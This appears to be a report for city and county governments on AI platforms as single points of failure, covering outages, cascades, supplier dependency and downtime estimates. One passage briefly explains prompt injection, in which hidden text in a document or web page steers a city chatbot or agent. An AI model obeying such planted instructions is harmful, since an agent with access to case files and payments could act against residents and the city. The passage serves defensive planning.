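# Single points of failure in city services that run on AI, and how local governments can protect generative AI from attack

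## Generative AI in city services and what a single point of failure is

Generative AI is software that writes text, makes images or processes documents in response to instructions in ordinary language. City and county governments in the United States use it to answer residents' questions, check permit applications and help staff with drafting and paperwork. They often buy it as an AI platform, which bundles the model, hosting, login and connecting software from one supplier. When several services run on the same platform, it can become a single point of failure, which is a part whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it. Sharing a platform also helps attackers, because a trick that manipulates one service may work on the rest.

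### How a city chatbot finds its answers

The best-known examples of generative AI are ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini, the three that the City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* names. Each is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many different products run on. A text model learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict what comes next, and is then trained further to follow instructions. Its knowledge of any one city's fence rules or trash schedule is patchy, but it may still write about them confidently.

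The usual remedy is to let the model look things up. *RAG*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a resident asks whether a backyard fence needs a permit. A search program finds passages on the city's web pages that seem to match the question. The chatbot software combines those passages with the question, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. The city can change the answer by editing the page, without retraining the model. But the page may be out of date, the search may pick the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one, and the reply looks equally polished to the resident in each case.

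Boston has added a search of this kind, which runs on Gemini, to the 60 most visited pages of its website. As of December 2025, 34.3% of the feedback on it was positive, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary search. This feedback measures whether people liked the answers, which isn't quite the same as whether they were right, and Boston warns users that the tool "can occasionally provide unexpected results".

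An agent answers questions like a chatbot, but also takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund. The glossary definition from the US Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, emphasizes planning and the use of external tools. The model writes a request, such as "find this parcel" or "refund this fee". Ordinary software carries it out through an API, a defined channel through which one program requests data or actions from another. The result then goes back to the model, which chooses the next step.

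The line between a chatbot and an agent is blurry. Maricopa County, Arizona, launched a public assistant named Mari in June 2026, after testing it on 11,000 prompts. Quinlan (2026), in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*, describes how it finds the nearest facility for a resident. Mapping tools locate the resident's address, measure the distance to each candidate and return the closest, and Mari stores the address for the next question. That technically makes Mari an agent, but the uses Quinlan describes are all look-ups, so a mistake would misinform a resident but not change the county's records. If an agent can move money or close a case, its mistakes can also change accounts and records.

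### What cities run

San Francisco made one of the largest rollouts, opening Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to nearly 30,000 employees, including nurses and social workers. Smart Cities Dive dates the launch to July 14, 2025. According to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government*, the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at launch, and the city's existing Microsoft licence covered it at no extra cost. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* also list ChatGPT Enterprise, Snowflake Cortex and Adobe's tools as approved. Piedmont Exedra reported in August 2026 that the city had 43 AI tools in eight departments. Many of these tools do one narrow job, such as reading the brain scans of stroke patients.

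San Diego, which has 13,000 staff, used more than one AI supplier from the start. It began deploying Google Gemini and two Microsoft Copilot products in 2025 (Andrews, 2026, *How San Diego built a foundation for AI at scale*). A staff survey put the time saved at 47,500 hours a year, though self-reported hours are weak evidence. A more telling result is that most respondents said losing the technology would cause significant disruption, which suggests that staff came to depend on it heavily within about a year.

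Seattle tested Copilot Chat with 500 employees in late 2025 and planned to offer it to all staff from February 2026. A new mayor, Katie Wilson, then took office and paused the rollout, as *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026) reports. On May 4, Wilson approved the tool for all staff in a letter, *Seattle’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (City of Seattle, 2026). She also announced in the letter that the city would block generally available AI tools that it had not fully reviewed.

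Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) counts 22 approved AI products in active use on April 1. The city also has a series of pilots, including CivCheck, a screening tool that cut the average time for permit intake review by about half in its trial. But Seattle's general-purpose AI tools rely heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft makes both Copilot Chat and Copilot Studio, the tool staff are to use to build their own AI applications. The city also plans to buy nebulaONE, a tool for making agents that is hosted in Seattle's account on Microsoft's cloud.

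### Single points, common causes and cascades

Engineers had terms for these dependencies long before AI. If an island neighborhood has only one bridge, that bridge is a single point of failure. When it closes, fire engines, school buses and garbage trucks can't get across, even though nothing is wrong with them.

Adding backups may not protect a city service from a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. For example, a city hall might pay two companies for separate internet lines so that one can cover for the other. If both companies laid their cables in the same trench, a backhoe could cut both lines at once.

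In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a burst water main floods an electrical substation, the traffic signals lose power, and the crew sent to repair the main gets stuck in the resulting traffic jam. A cascade can reach services that share no equipment with the part that failed first, so it is hard to spot from a list of contracts.

The same reasoning applies to San Francisco's approved AI tools. ChatGPT Enterprise could serve as a backup for Copilot Chat, but Copilot is built on the same technology as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). A fault in Microsoft's hosting or login might well leave ChatGPT Enterprise untouched, but a fault in an OpenAI model that they share would affect both. City rules also allow data up to sensitivity level 4 in Copilot Chat but only up to level 3 in ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employee working with level 4 records could not switch to the backup.

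Maricopa County's setup has a similar shared part. The county built Mari and its internal counterpart, Marco, which answers employees' questions, on the same IBM conversational models. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, covers single points of failure together with supply-chain risk in its guidance for security officers. That grouping seems right, since the part that fails may belong to a supplier's supplier, with which the city has no contract.

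San Diego may soon be at risk of a cascading failure. State law requires 45 days' notice to labor organizations before certain purchases, and the city is building an AI-supported workflow with Google that will check departments' submissions and help start the notice period. The city expects more than 12,000 submissions this year. If the workflow went down and there were no simpler way to give notice, the notice periods would start late, and a software fault in one office would delay contracts in many others.

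### Stopping, answering wrongly, and serving an attacker

The failures described so far are mostly outages, which are the easiest kind to notice because screens show errors, phones ring and someone calls the supplier. Microsoft had such an outage in November 2026. Outages can also have non-technical causes. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Reuters report that in June 2026 the Trump administration, on national security grounds, ordered Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to cut off access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A group of vetted US organizations regained access that month. A city outside that group would have lost any chatbot that depended on one of the two models, even if every server was working.

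A platform can also keep running and give wrong answers. If a supplier updated its model and the new version misread the income limit in a benefits rule, uptime monitoring would still show a healthy service. The model would misinform everyone who asked about the rule, in every service that relies on it, while a clerk who made the same mistake would misinform only the people in one line. Seattle's AI policy makes this point about scale, and San Francisco's technology chief, Michael Makstman, told Piedmont Exedra that a city's information "may affect somebody's food for their family for the next day". For that reason, he wants a much higher bar for public-facing AI than for staff tools.

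Finally, an attacker can turn the platform against its owner, mainly through prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI system follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or hide it in a document, email or web page that the system reads. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which draws on a report by the Center for Internet Security, explains that this works because language models do not separate instructions from other data. A chatbot gives the model the user's question and any fetched passages as one block of text. The harm depends largely on what the system can reach, so an agent with access to case files and payments can do a good deal of damage.

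These failures need different defenses. A second supplier helps when the first one stops. It helps less against wrong answers if both systems read the same outdated page, and it is weak protection against prompt injection because language models in general share the underlying flaw. Being able to switch the platform off helps in all these cases. A city that discovers bad benefit decisions or a hijacked agent will want to do this, but it can keep services running only if they have a fallback, a simpler way to operate when their usual system is down. Preparing for outages is therefore also a security measure.

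### Why cities end up with one supplier

Cities seem to become dependent on AI products mostly through a series of reasonable decisions. The first often predates AI, so a city can become dependent without ever having bought an AI product. Sanford writes that Seattle, like most local governments, is a Microsoft 365 customer, so Copilot Chat comes with what the city already pays for. A competitor's product would require a purchase, a contract and another security review. In remarks that Seattle IT (2023) reprinted, Jim Loter, the city's interim technology chief, observed that the big software companies were starting to license generative AI and build it into their suites, so employees who kept to their usual tools would be using it regardless.

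A second platform also needs staff to run it. *Adopting AI in Local Government with Privacy and Equity in Mind* (Dsouza and Earle, 2026), a study with the City of Oakland, describes local governments that must meet their communities' needs with fewer resources after federal cuts. Khaled Tawfik, San Jose's information chief, chairs the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share AI policies. Tawfik offers these policies to cities that lack the means to write their own, which can copy the text, adjust it and add a logo. A city that can't write its own AI policy is unlikely to keep two AI platforms configured and its staff trained on both.

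Oversight also gives cities a reason to use a single AI platform. With one approved assistant, a city has one set of privacy terms to check and one place to look for public records. Wilson's letter cites privacy, transparency and records protection as reasons for Seattle's choice. Some local governments in Washington State have told staff to use only Copilot, for security reasons. San Diego reviews every proposal centrally to limit what its information chief calls "rogue AI". For each new request, Seattle's reviewers sensibly ask whether an existing city tool already does the job. If it does, another task moves onto the same platform.

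Consolidation is reasonable, since unmanaged chatbots leak data and one well-run platform may fail less often than two neglected ones. But the savings appear in this year's budget, while the risk of relying on one platform stays hidden until something breaks.

AI assistants have recently become cheaper for local governments, at least in California. The state's June 2026 agreement with Anthropic gives cities and counties Claude at half price, and on December 4 OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced ChatGPT Enterprise for state and local agencies with no monthly platform fee per user and half off usage. A city that relies on Copilot can now add a second assistant cheaply. But the discounts could also lead many more governments to rely on the same few companies, so that one fault would affect many city halls on the same day. San Francisco is testing a model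 of its own, partly because using many different models is expensive. If it spreads across departments in 2027, as officials hope, the city will depend less on outside suppliers, but its departments will share a dependence on the in-house model.

### An invented city

Cities rarely publish enough about their systems for a complete worked example, so this one uses an invented city and invented figures. The city has 150,000 residents and 1,200 employees, and four of its services run on one AI platform.

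| Service | What it does | What it can change | Invented volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident chatbot | Answers questions on the website and the city's information line, using city web pages | Nothing; it only looks things up | 400 questions per weekday |
| Permit intake | Checks applications for missing documents and opens a file | Creates permit records; charges and refunds fees | 40 applications per weekday |
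| Benefit intake | Reads pay slips and other uploads from people seeking help with rent or utility bills | Opens cases and prepares payments, which a caseworker approves | 60 applications per weekday |
| Staff assistant | Drafts, summarizes, and searches internal documents and email | Saves drafts in employees' accounts | 1,200 employees with access |

The four services share a foundation model, a hosting account, a login system and a contract. The city's website, its telephone system and the databases that hold permits and benefit cases come from other companies and would keep working if the AI platform went down. The information technology office has 20 people, and one of them looks after the platform.

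If the shared login fails, all four services stop within minutes of each other, even though they look unrelated to residents and the city's departments budget for them separately. The services also share a model, so a resident who uploads a pay slip to the benefit service sends its text to the same model that processes the staff's email.

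## What outages of shared platforms have done to local governments

At 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on November 12, 2026, Microsoft engineers received an alert that customers were having trouble with their email. The trouble lasted almost 24 hours and spread to most of Microsoft 365, the company's office software suite. City halls, courts and police forces in several countries lost email at the same time, and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also went down. No AI model caused the outage, but Microsoft's unusually detailed explanation lets officials follow how a fault at one supplier reached so many public services.

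### A hidden defect and three ordinary conditions

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other Microsoft 365 services pass through the same large group of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed an update on these servers to fix an earlier problem, but the update introduced a new defect. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on November 20, the defect affected a Windows configuration that Exchange Online uses and did not affect standard Windows.

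The defect involved a lock, which lets one task on a server use a shared resource while others wait. A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more can end up waiting. On newer gateway servers under heavy load, the backlog could use up the processor and memory until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The company then released the update gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

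On November 12, North American traffic reached its daily peak when planned maintenance had already reduced the number of working servers. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also run into a problem about 15 hours earlier and automatically moved its traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Microsoft's report describes this combination as within the normal range, and it would have disrupted nothing without the defect.

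The preliminary report of November 15 put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an "unrelated issue from the previous day", according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work, which a system with some spare capacity can absorb. But when the first servers locked up, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy ones, as it should. Those servers had the same defect and now carried a heavier load, so they locked up too.

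More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. If all the traffic had landed on the remaining fifth, each would have faced about five times its usual load. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem kept them from working. The backup servers therefore shared a cause of failure, and automatic rerouting turned that failure into a cascade.

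### Why the repair took so long

The main events are listed below in Eastern time. The times come from three accounts of Microsoft's reports, by Information Age, Office Watch (*Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026) and 365Fanatic (*Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). The time of the first public notice comes from ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026).

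| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 11:20 a.m. | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about email |
| Shortly before 1 p.m. | Microsoft first posts publicly that it is investigating |
| 2:20 p.m. | Engineers have worked out that failed servers, not extra users, explain the high load |
| 5 p.m. | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty parts have not worked |
| Friday, 2:20 a.m. | Engineers begin installing a fix |
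| 9:17 a.m. | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 11:10 a.m. | The disruption officially ends |
| 11:15 p.m. | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

City technology staff would have seen failed logins for more than an hour before Microsoft's first public post. Microsoft's engineers took three hours to interpret the high load correctly. Even then, restarting servers did little, because waiting connections overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back.

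Microsoft normally rolls back a bad update, but it could not do so quickly this time because the faulty code was months old. Engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier behavior, then took servers offline in groups to install it (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*). They then returned capacity gradually.

Microsoft had a second gateway, built differently from the first, and Teams could use either one. Exchange Online could not switch "for scale reasons", a phrase Office Watch quotes, presumably because the second gateway was too small for its email traffic. A backup that works for a small service may be useless for a large one, and a city would have trouble finding this out from the outside.

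The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though it was shorter for many customers. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* describes nearly 18 hours of trouble in Redmond's own organization (Redmond, 2026). Email traffic stayed 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours, then ran 19% above normal as delayed messages arrived (Rijo, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail*). These messages did not bounce because Microsoft had extended the time limit for delivering incoming mail.

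Early explanations were less reliable than the later reports. On Friday Microsoft traced the incident to an earlier network capacity upgrade and said that it was "not related to cyber" or to AI agents, according to AP's *Microsoft updates effort to fully restore service after global outage* (2026). Its conclusion that there was no attack has held up. The explanation that a hidden defect had combined with three ordinary conditions came several days later, long after cities had to choose their response.

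### What stopped and what kept working

Austin told residents on Thursday that its employees "cannot receive or send emails at this time". Baltimore said on Friday that city services were running normally but email was delayed. New York City's emergency management department warned of delays in reaching agencies by email and in using online services that rely on Microsoft. *Microsoft outage hits courts, Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some local governments also had trouble with their phones. One possible reason is that organizations can run their office phones through Teams.

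Jacksonville, Florida, lost email and some other software in a Microsoft 365 outage. The Jacksonville Focal's *Microsoft 365 Outage Hits Jacksonville City Email, Services* (2026) reports that the city said public safety was not affected at the time. Residents could still request services by calling 630-CITY or using the city's request website, neither of which passed through Microsoft's gateway. The website appears to run on Oracle's customer service software, which would explain why it stayed up.

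That year Jacksonville had also begun to give its employees Copilot. *City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services*, by Lister (2026), describes a citywide rollout in June for writing emails, summarizing documents and producing reports. Public works staff were testing another AI product, SwiftGov, for the first review of permits, and accounting staff used AI to take in invoices. A spokesperson said the mayor's office and department directors had told employees to use AI to serve the community with potentially fewer staff.

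The city did not say how many employees or departments lost Copilot in the November outage, so the effect on its work is unclear. Staff could presumably still write a report without it. That may change if the city does reduce its staff, because the remaining employees would have less time to do the work by hand during an outage.

A Microsoft outage disrupted email and other communications at local agencies around Phoenix, Arizona, but first responders kept responding to emergency calls (Caffrey, 2026, *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*). Emergency crews rely on radios, telephones and dispatch software, which can keep working when email is down.

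In the most worrying case, Maine's courts warned that they might not have received requests for protection orders that people had filed by email. A protection order tells someone to stay away from a person they may harm, so a day's delay can be dangerous. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Lotz that courts typically have manual backup plans. Such a plan helps clerks handle requests without a working computer, but it does less for a request that no one at the court has seen, unless the applicant learns about the problem and calls.

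In Britain, police forces including Hertfordshire and Dorset asked people who needed help to phone instead of using online forms. The UK Supreme Court stopped receiving email too, but said its contact forms and filing portal were working as usual. Unlike the court's forms, the police forms may have delivered their contents by email. Staff could find such a dependency by tracing one test submission from the web page to the person who reads it.

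### Whether any 911 service failed

During the Microsoft outage, user reports that 911 was down rose from 37 to nearly 300, some of them from New York (Cole, 2026, *911 Down reports rise near 300 as Microsoft outage spreads*). These reports are weak evidence that 911 calls failed, because people may also file them after seeing a rumor or noticing that a police department's email is down.

The available statements from officials suggest otherwise, but they don't cover every place. Jacksonville reported no effect on public safety and told people to call 911 in an emergency. Phoenix-area crews were answering calls. The part of New York City's warning that ABC News quotes concerns email and online services and doesn't mention 911, so it remains unclear whether every emergency call there got through. A city can prevent some of this confusion by saying early, on a channel that doesn't depend on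 the failed platform, whether 911 is working.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The Jacksonville Focal reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said Microsoft had compared the November outage to the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike makes software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update on July 19, 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and governments.

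The computers crashed because CrowdStrike's update made its security software look for 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the twenty-first, it went outside the memory it was allowed to use. Because the software runs at the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer, often again on restarting. An automatic check should have caught the mistake but also had a bug. CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once; sending it to a small group first could have revealed the problem.

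CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took about ten days to get roughly 99% of the Windows machines running its software back online. Someone usually had to start each crashed computer in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, and encrypted computers could also need a recovery key. In Microsoft's outage, the company took most of a day to produce a fix, but customers had nothing to repair.

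If all 1,200 employees in the invented city had one computer each, and every computer crashed and took 15 minutes to fix, the repairs would take 300 hours of work. That is 15 hours for each of the 20 people in the information technology office, before they get to servers or the computers in police cars. All these figures are invented. The repairs would take longer in a city that keeps its recovery keys on one of the crashed servers.

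The 2024 failure also affected emergency services more directly. Alaska's state troopers reported that many 911 and non-emergency call centers were not working correctly. Portland, Oregon, declared a state of emergency. Phoenix police said the failure had affected their computerized dispatch center, although 911 callers could still get help. The fault was inside the computers that dispatchers and other staff used, unlike the November 2026 fault, which was in a remote gateway. A list of a city's online suppliers could miss this kind of dependency, because security software seems to be part of the computer.

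### The attack on CodeRED in November 2025

Cities, counties and police departments across the United States used CodeRED, an emergency alert service, to call, text or email residents about fires, floods and missing people. OnSolve, part of the security company Crisis24, supplied the service. In November 2025 the criminal group INC Ransom attacked CodeRED with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. The group said it got in on November 1 and encrypted the files on November 10.

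Crisis24 abandoned the old system and moved customers to a replacement. It restored their data from a backup dated March 31, so accounts residents had created over the following seven months were missing. The attackers also took names, addresses, phone numbers and account passwords. Many governments were still without the service two weeks after the attack, and Douglas County, Colorado, ended its contract.

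While the CodeRED alert system was down, officials could post on social media, knock on doors or use IPAWS, the federal system that sends alerts to phones in an area without requiring people to sign up. But local agencies send IPAWS alerts through commercial software such as CodeRED. A county with no other way to access IPAWS would have lost both its main alert system and the federal backup.

Recovery was slower than after Microsoft's outage partly because this was an attack. Once engineers have found a defect, they can fix it and restart the same servers. After a break-in, a supplier must assume the attackers may have altered anything they could reach, so starting again on new systems may be safer. The age of the last good backup then matters a great deal, so a city should ask about it before signing a contract.

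### How far these cases apply to AI platforms

An AI platform relies on servers, logins and updates just as email does, so it can fail in the same ways. Copilot is one example. Office Watch found that the trouble outside email was mostly in features that rely on Exchange Online. The model behind Copilot may have been working throughout, but employees still couldn't rely on it to summarize the morning's mail. A test question that needs a real city document or mailbox would catch this kind of failure, which monitoring the model alone would miss.

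ABC News reports that some services involving Claude also had trouble during the outage. Claude is a different model from a different company, so the affected services probably relied on something from Microsoft, such as email or files. A city that kept Claude as a backup for Copilot could have had trouble with both on the same afternoon. The city would have to test the backup with its Microsoft services switched off to find out whether it depends on them.

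If thousands of governments and businesses switched to the same backup AI supplier in the same hour, they could overload it, much as rerouted traffic overloaded the healthy servers in Microsoft's gateway. This is an inference from that failure, and a large supplier might have enough spare capacity. But AI services sometimes fail at the same time, as several did on September 3, 2026, and a promise of extra capacity in an emergency is more useful if the contract states the amount.

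Updates to AI models may be harder to judge than the updates that failed here. Microsoft's gradual rollout missed a defect because the conditions that triggered it did not occur for three months. A new model version could have a similar hidden fault, such as misreading a rare kind of pay slip, that goes unnoticed through months of ordinary use. The servers would keep responding, so no traffic system would reroute users away from them. In all three cases the failure was fairly visible, with frozen mailboxes, crashed screens or an alert system that could not send. These cases give almost no evidence of how quickly a city would notice that its AI was giving wrong answers or that an attacker was steering it.

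The CodeRED attack is the most similar of the three cases to an attack on an AI platform, although INC Ransom used ordinary ransomware rather than prompt injection. An AI supplier may hold more sensitive material than an alert service. In the invented city, a break-in at the supplier could expose residents' pay slips and employees' email and stop all four services.

Officials also can't use these cases to estimate how often such failures happen, since people remember the cases for their size. The cases don't show how badly a city would suffer from losing AI alone, either. In the invented city, an outage with the same hours as Microsoft's would cover about one working day and affect roughly 400 chatbot questions, 40 permit applications and 60 benefit applications. Caseworkers could read the day's pay slips themselves if the uploads were stored outside the AI platform.

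## Finding the single points of failure and estimating the downtime

A city can roughly estimate how many hours its AI services will be down next year by listing the parts each service needs and finding out how often those parts fail. The city can also use the list to find the single points of failure, which are the parts that several services need.

### Making the map

The official begins by listing services, meaning tasks that residents and staff complete, such as applying for a permit, because a list of contracts would miss some of the AI. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, which sets out a mapping method for British financial firms, Shelby (2026) observes that AI often arrives inside a product the firm already buys, or when a project team adds it to a workflow without updating the inventory. A city can catch some of these cases by checking which programs use its login system and asking departments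 which of their software has gained AI features since purchase.

Next, the official follows one real request through every layer that handles it. Suppose a contractor uploads a permit application. The file crosses the network, and the permit software logs in to the AI platform. Connecting software turns the file into text, fetches matching records from the city's data and sends both to the model. The model runs in a cloud region, a group of data centers that a cloud company manages together, and on chips at a particular computing site. For each layer, the official writes down the part's name, the company that runs it and what happens to the service if the part is unavailable.

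Sorting the finished list by part instead of by service shows which services share a part. This works only if each part has the same name throughout. Products from different vendors may run on the same foundation model under brand names that don't identify it, so the list needs to include the model's own name and version.

Then the city asks its suppliers which parts they rent from others. Useful questions include:

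- Which foundation model does the product use, and can it switch to another if that one fails?
- Which cloud company, region and computing sites run it, and where is the backup?
- Does the government edition have its own servers, login and model, or does it share them with the ordinary product?
- How much notice will the city get before any of this changes?

The government edition of an AI service can fail at the same time as the ordinary one. On February 25, 2026, a single incident affected Claude's public website, its API, its coding tool and Claude for Government, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The company resolved it within about 20 minutes of its first notice, but a city that had listed the government edition as a backup for the ordinary one would have lost both.

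Answers also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, makes the competing chatbot Grok. The deal covers two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, and either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a securities filing quoted by Willison (2026). Each entry on the map needs a date, because a map made in April would have missed this link and today's could be wrong by spring.

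Some suppliers won't say what their services depend on, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* says it is nearly impossible to tell from outside where two AI services share a dependency. The cautious choice is to treat an unknown dependency as shared until the supplier shows otherwise.

### The map of the invented city

The invented city's map looks like this after one round of questions. All the details are invented.

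| Layer | Part | Services that stop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | City hall's internet line | Permit intake, benefit intake, staff assistant |
| Login | The AI platform's login | All four |
| City data | Web pages, permit records, benefit cases, staff files | One service for each |
| Connecting software | A program that turns uploads into text | Permit intake, benefit intake |
| Model | One foundation model | All four |
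| Cloud region | One region, which the AI supplier rents | All four |
| Computing site | The supplier hasn't said | All four, until it answers |

The login appears under the resident chatbot because the chatbot's software has to log in to the platform, even though residents never do. The program that reads uploads is also easy to overlook because it is small and has no contract of its own, but both services that handle money stop without it.

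Shelby decides which entries deserve attention by rating each AI component on how critical it is and how easily the organization could manage without it. Another supplier might take over, the service might continue in a reduced or manual form, or there might be no alternative. In the invented city, benefit intake is the most critical of the four, since a family can lose its home if a rent payment is late. Caseworkers can take over from the AI as long as the city employs enough of them.

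Shelby also assesses each supplier as a whole, because several minor uses can add up to a major exposure. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives an example similar to the invented city, in which a customer assistant, staff tools and document checks all depend on a single model supplier. Reviewers who assessed each product separately could approve all of them without noticing that an outage at the supplier would stop them all.

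### From percentages to hours

Availability is the share of time a service works. When a service needs several parts at once, the official multiplies their availabilities. Suppose that in the invented city the network and the login each work 99.9% of the time, the upload reader and permit records together 99.4%, and the model service 99.5%. Permit intake then works for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.994 × 0.995 = 98.7%

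of the time. The missing 1.3% of a year's 8,760 hours is about 113 hours. The cloud region and the computing site have no figures of their own here because the model supplier's 99.5% already includes their faults, and counting them again would exaggerate the downtime.

Adding the four downtimes gives nearly the same total, 114 hours, and makes it easier to see which part causes the most downtime. The upload reader and permit records account for 53 of those hours. Raising their availability from 99.4% to 99.8% would cut downtime by about 35 hours a year, while raising the login's from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut it by only 8. If the faults were spread evenly through the year, about 26 of the 113 hours would fall within the 2,000 office hours, and about 130 of the year's 10,000 permit applications would arrive while the service was down.

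The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently. If their faults tend to coincide, the service loses less time, because two parts that are down in the same hour cause only one hour of downtime. In the extreme case, every other fault would fall within the 53 hours already lost to the upload reader and records. The estimate of 113 hours is therefore cautious. For backups, however, assuming independence underestimates the downtime if faults tend to coincide, because a backup doesn't help when both systems are down.

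An average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A service with 99.5% availability could be down for 50 minutes every week or for 44 hours once a year. Residents might hardly notice the weekly faults, while the single long outage could delay benefit payments by two days. Microsoft's November 2026 outage lasted almost 24 hours, which alone would limit a service to about 99.7% availability for the year. A city should ask its suppliers for the number of incidents and the length of the longest one, as well as the percentage.

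### What AI suppliers report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish availability figures on their status pages. The table gives the figures that Notebookcheck collected in early September 2026 and an earlier one from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). The last column assumes that each rate holds for a year.

| Service | 90 days ending | Availability | Downtime in a year |
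|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | Early September | 99.94% | 5 hours |
| ChatGPT | Early September | 99.64% | 32 hours |
| Claude API | Early September | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Claude website | Early September | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| Claude API | Late April | 99.05% | 83 hours |

The ChatGPT figure applies to city employees who open ChatGPT in a browser. A chatbot for residents that a vendor built on OpenAI's models probably uses the APIs, which have about a sixth of the downtime. The two Claude API figures are a little over four months apart, and the yearly downtime they imply differs by almost half. A city that planned on one quarter's figure could be badly wrong about the next, so it makes sense to estimate downtime from both a good quarter and a bad one.

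Both companies also say that their figures are averages across all customer tiers and models. OpenAI logged 60 incidents between July 1 and September 3, and ChatGPT's 467 minutes of reported downtime would average less than eight minutes per incident, though some incidents involved other products. The September 3 incident alone lasted almost two hours, so OpenAI is probably counting a fault that affects only some users as a fraction of an outage. Even an accurate average can therefore understate the downtime for a city whose users were among those affected.

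The city can check suppliers' outage records by sending its own services a test question every few minutes and keeping the results. Customers' records can differ from suppliers'. OpenAI marked its September 3 incident as resolved at 12:15 p.m. Eastern time according to ITPro, or 12:55 p.m. according to Notebookcheck. Duke University's technology office, which offers staff and students both OpenAI's models and Claude, did not close its own notice until 2:33 p.m. (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). Some of the gap may only reflect caution at Duke.

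Suppliers don't always notice their own faults quickly either. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's AI hosting. About 60% of the failures were in the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts, in which an answer took too long to arrive. Automatic monitoring detected roughly 74% of the incidents, so a green status page during an apparent outage doesn't prove that the problem is at city hall.

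### Two suppliers and a shared cause

The value of a second supplier depends on how often both would be down at once. If two suppliers were each down for a share u of the time and failed independently, both would be down at once for a share u² of the time. With u = 0.5%, each supplier would be down for about 44 hours a year, and both at once for about 13 minutes.

To allow for shared causes, engineers split each supplier's downtime into two portions. A fraction β (beta) comes from events that take down both suppliers, such as a power failure at a computing site they both rent. The remaining (1 − β)u comes from each supplier's own faults, which matter only when they happen to coincide. The share of time that both are down, U, is then approximately

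U ≈ βu + ((1 − β)u)²

With β = 10%, shared events cause 4.4 hours of downtime a year and coincidental overlaps between separate outages add 0.2, for a total of about 4.6 hours. That is roughly 20 times the figure for independent suppliers, even though 90% of each supplier's downtime is still unrelated to the other's.

| β | Hours a year with both suppliers down (u = 0.5%) |
|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.2 |
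| 1% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 30% | 13.2 |
| 100% (always together) | 43.8 |

Even at β = 1%, shared causes account for most of the remaining downtime, so once a city has two suppliers, removing something they share helps more than making either of them slightly more reliable. There seems to be no public estimate of β for AI suppliers, so the 10% is an assumption, and an official should try several values.

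The second supplier also doesn't reduce downtime caused by the city's own parts. If permit intake in the invented city could switch between two model suppliers with β = 10%, but kept the same network, login, upload reader and records, its downtime would fall from 113 hours a year to about 74. Almost all of the remaining downtime would come from those other parts.

### The overlap of September 3, 2026

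Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other at about 9:25 a.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43 a.m. Claude recovered at 12:16 p.m. and Grok shortly after 1 p.m. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the suppliers' incident records and found that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Outages of one service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

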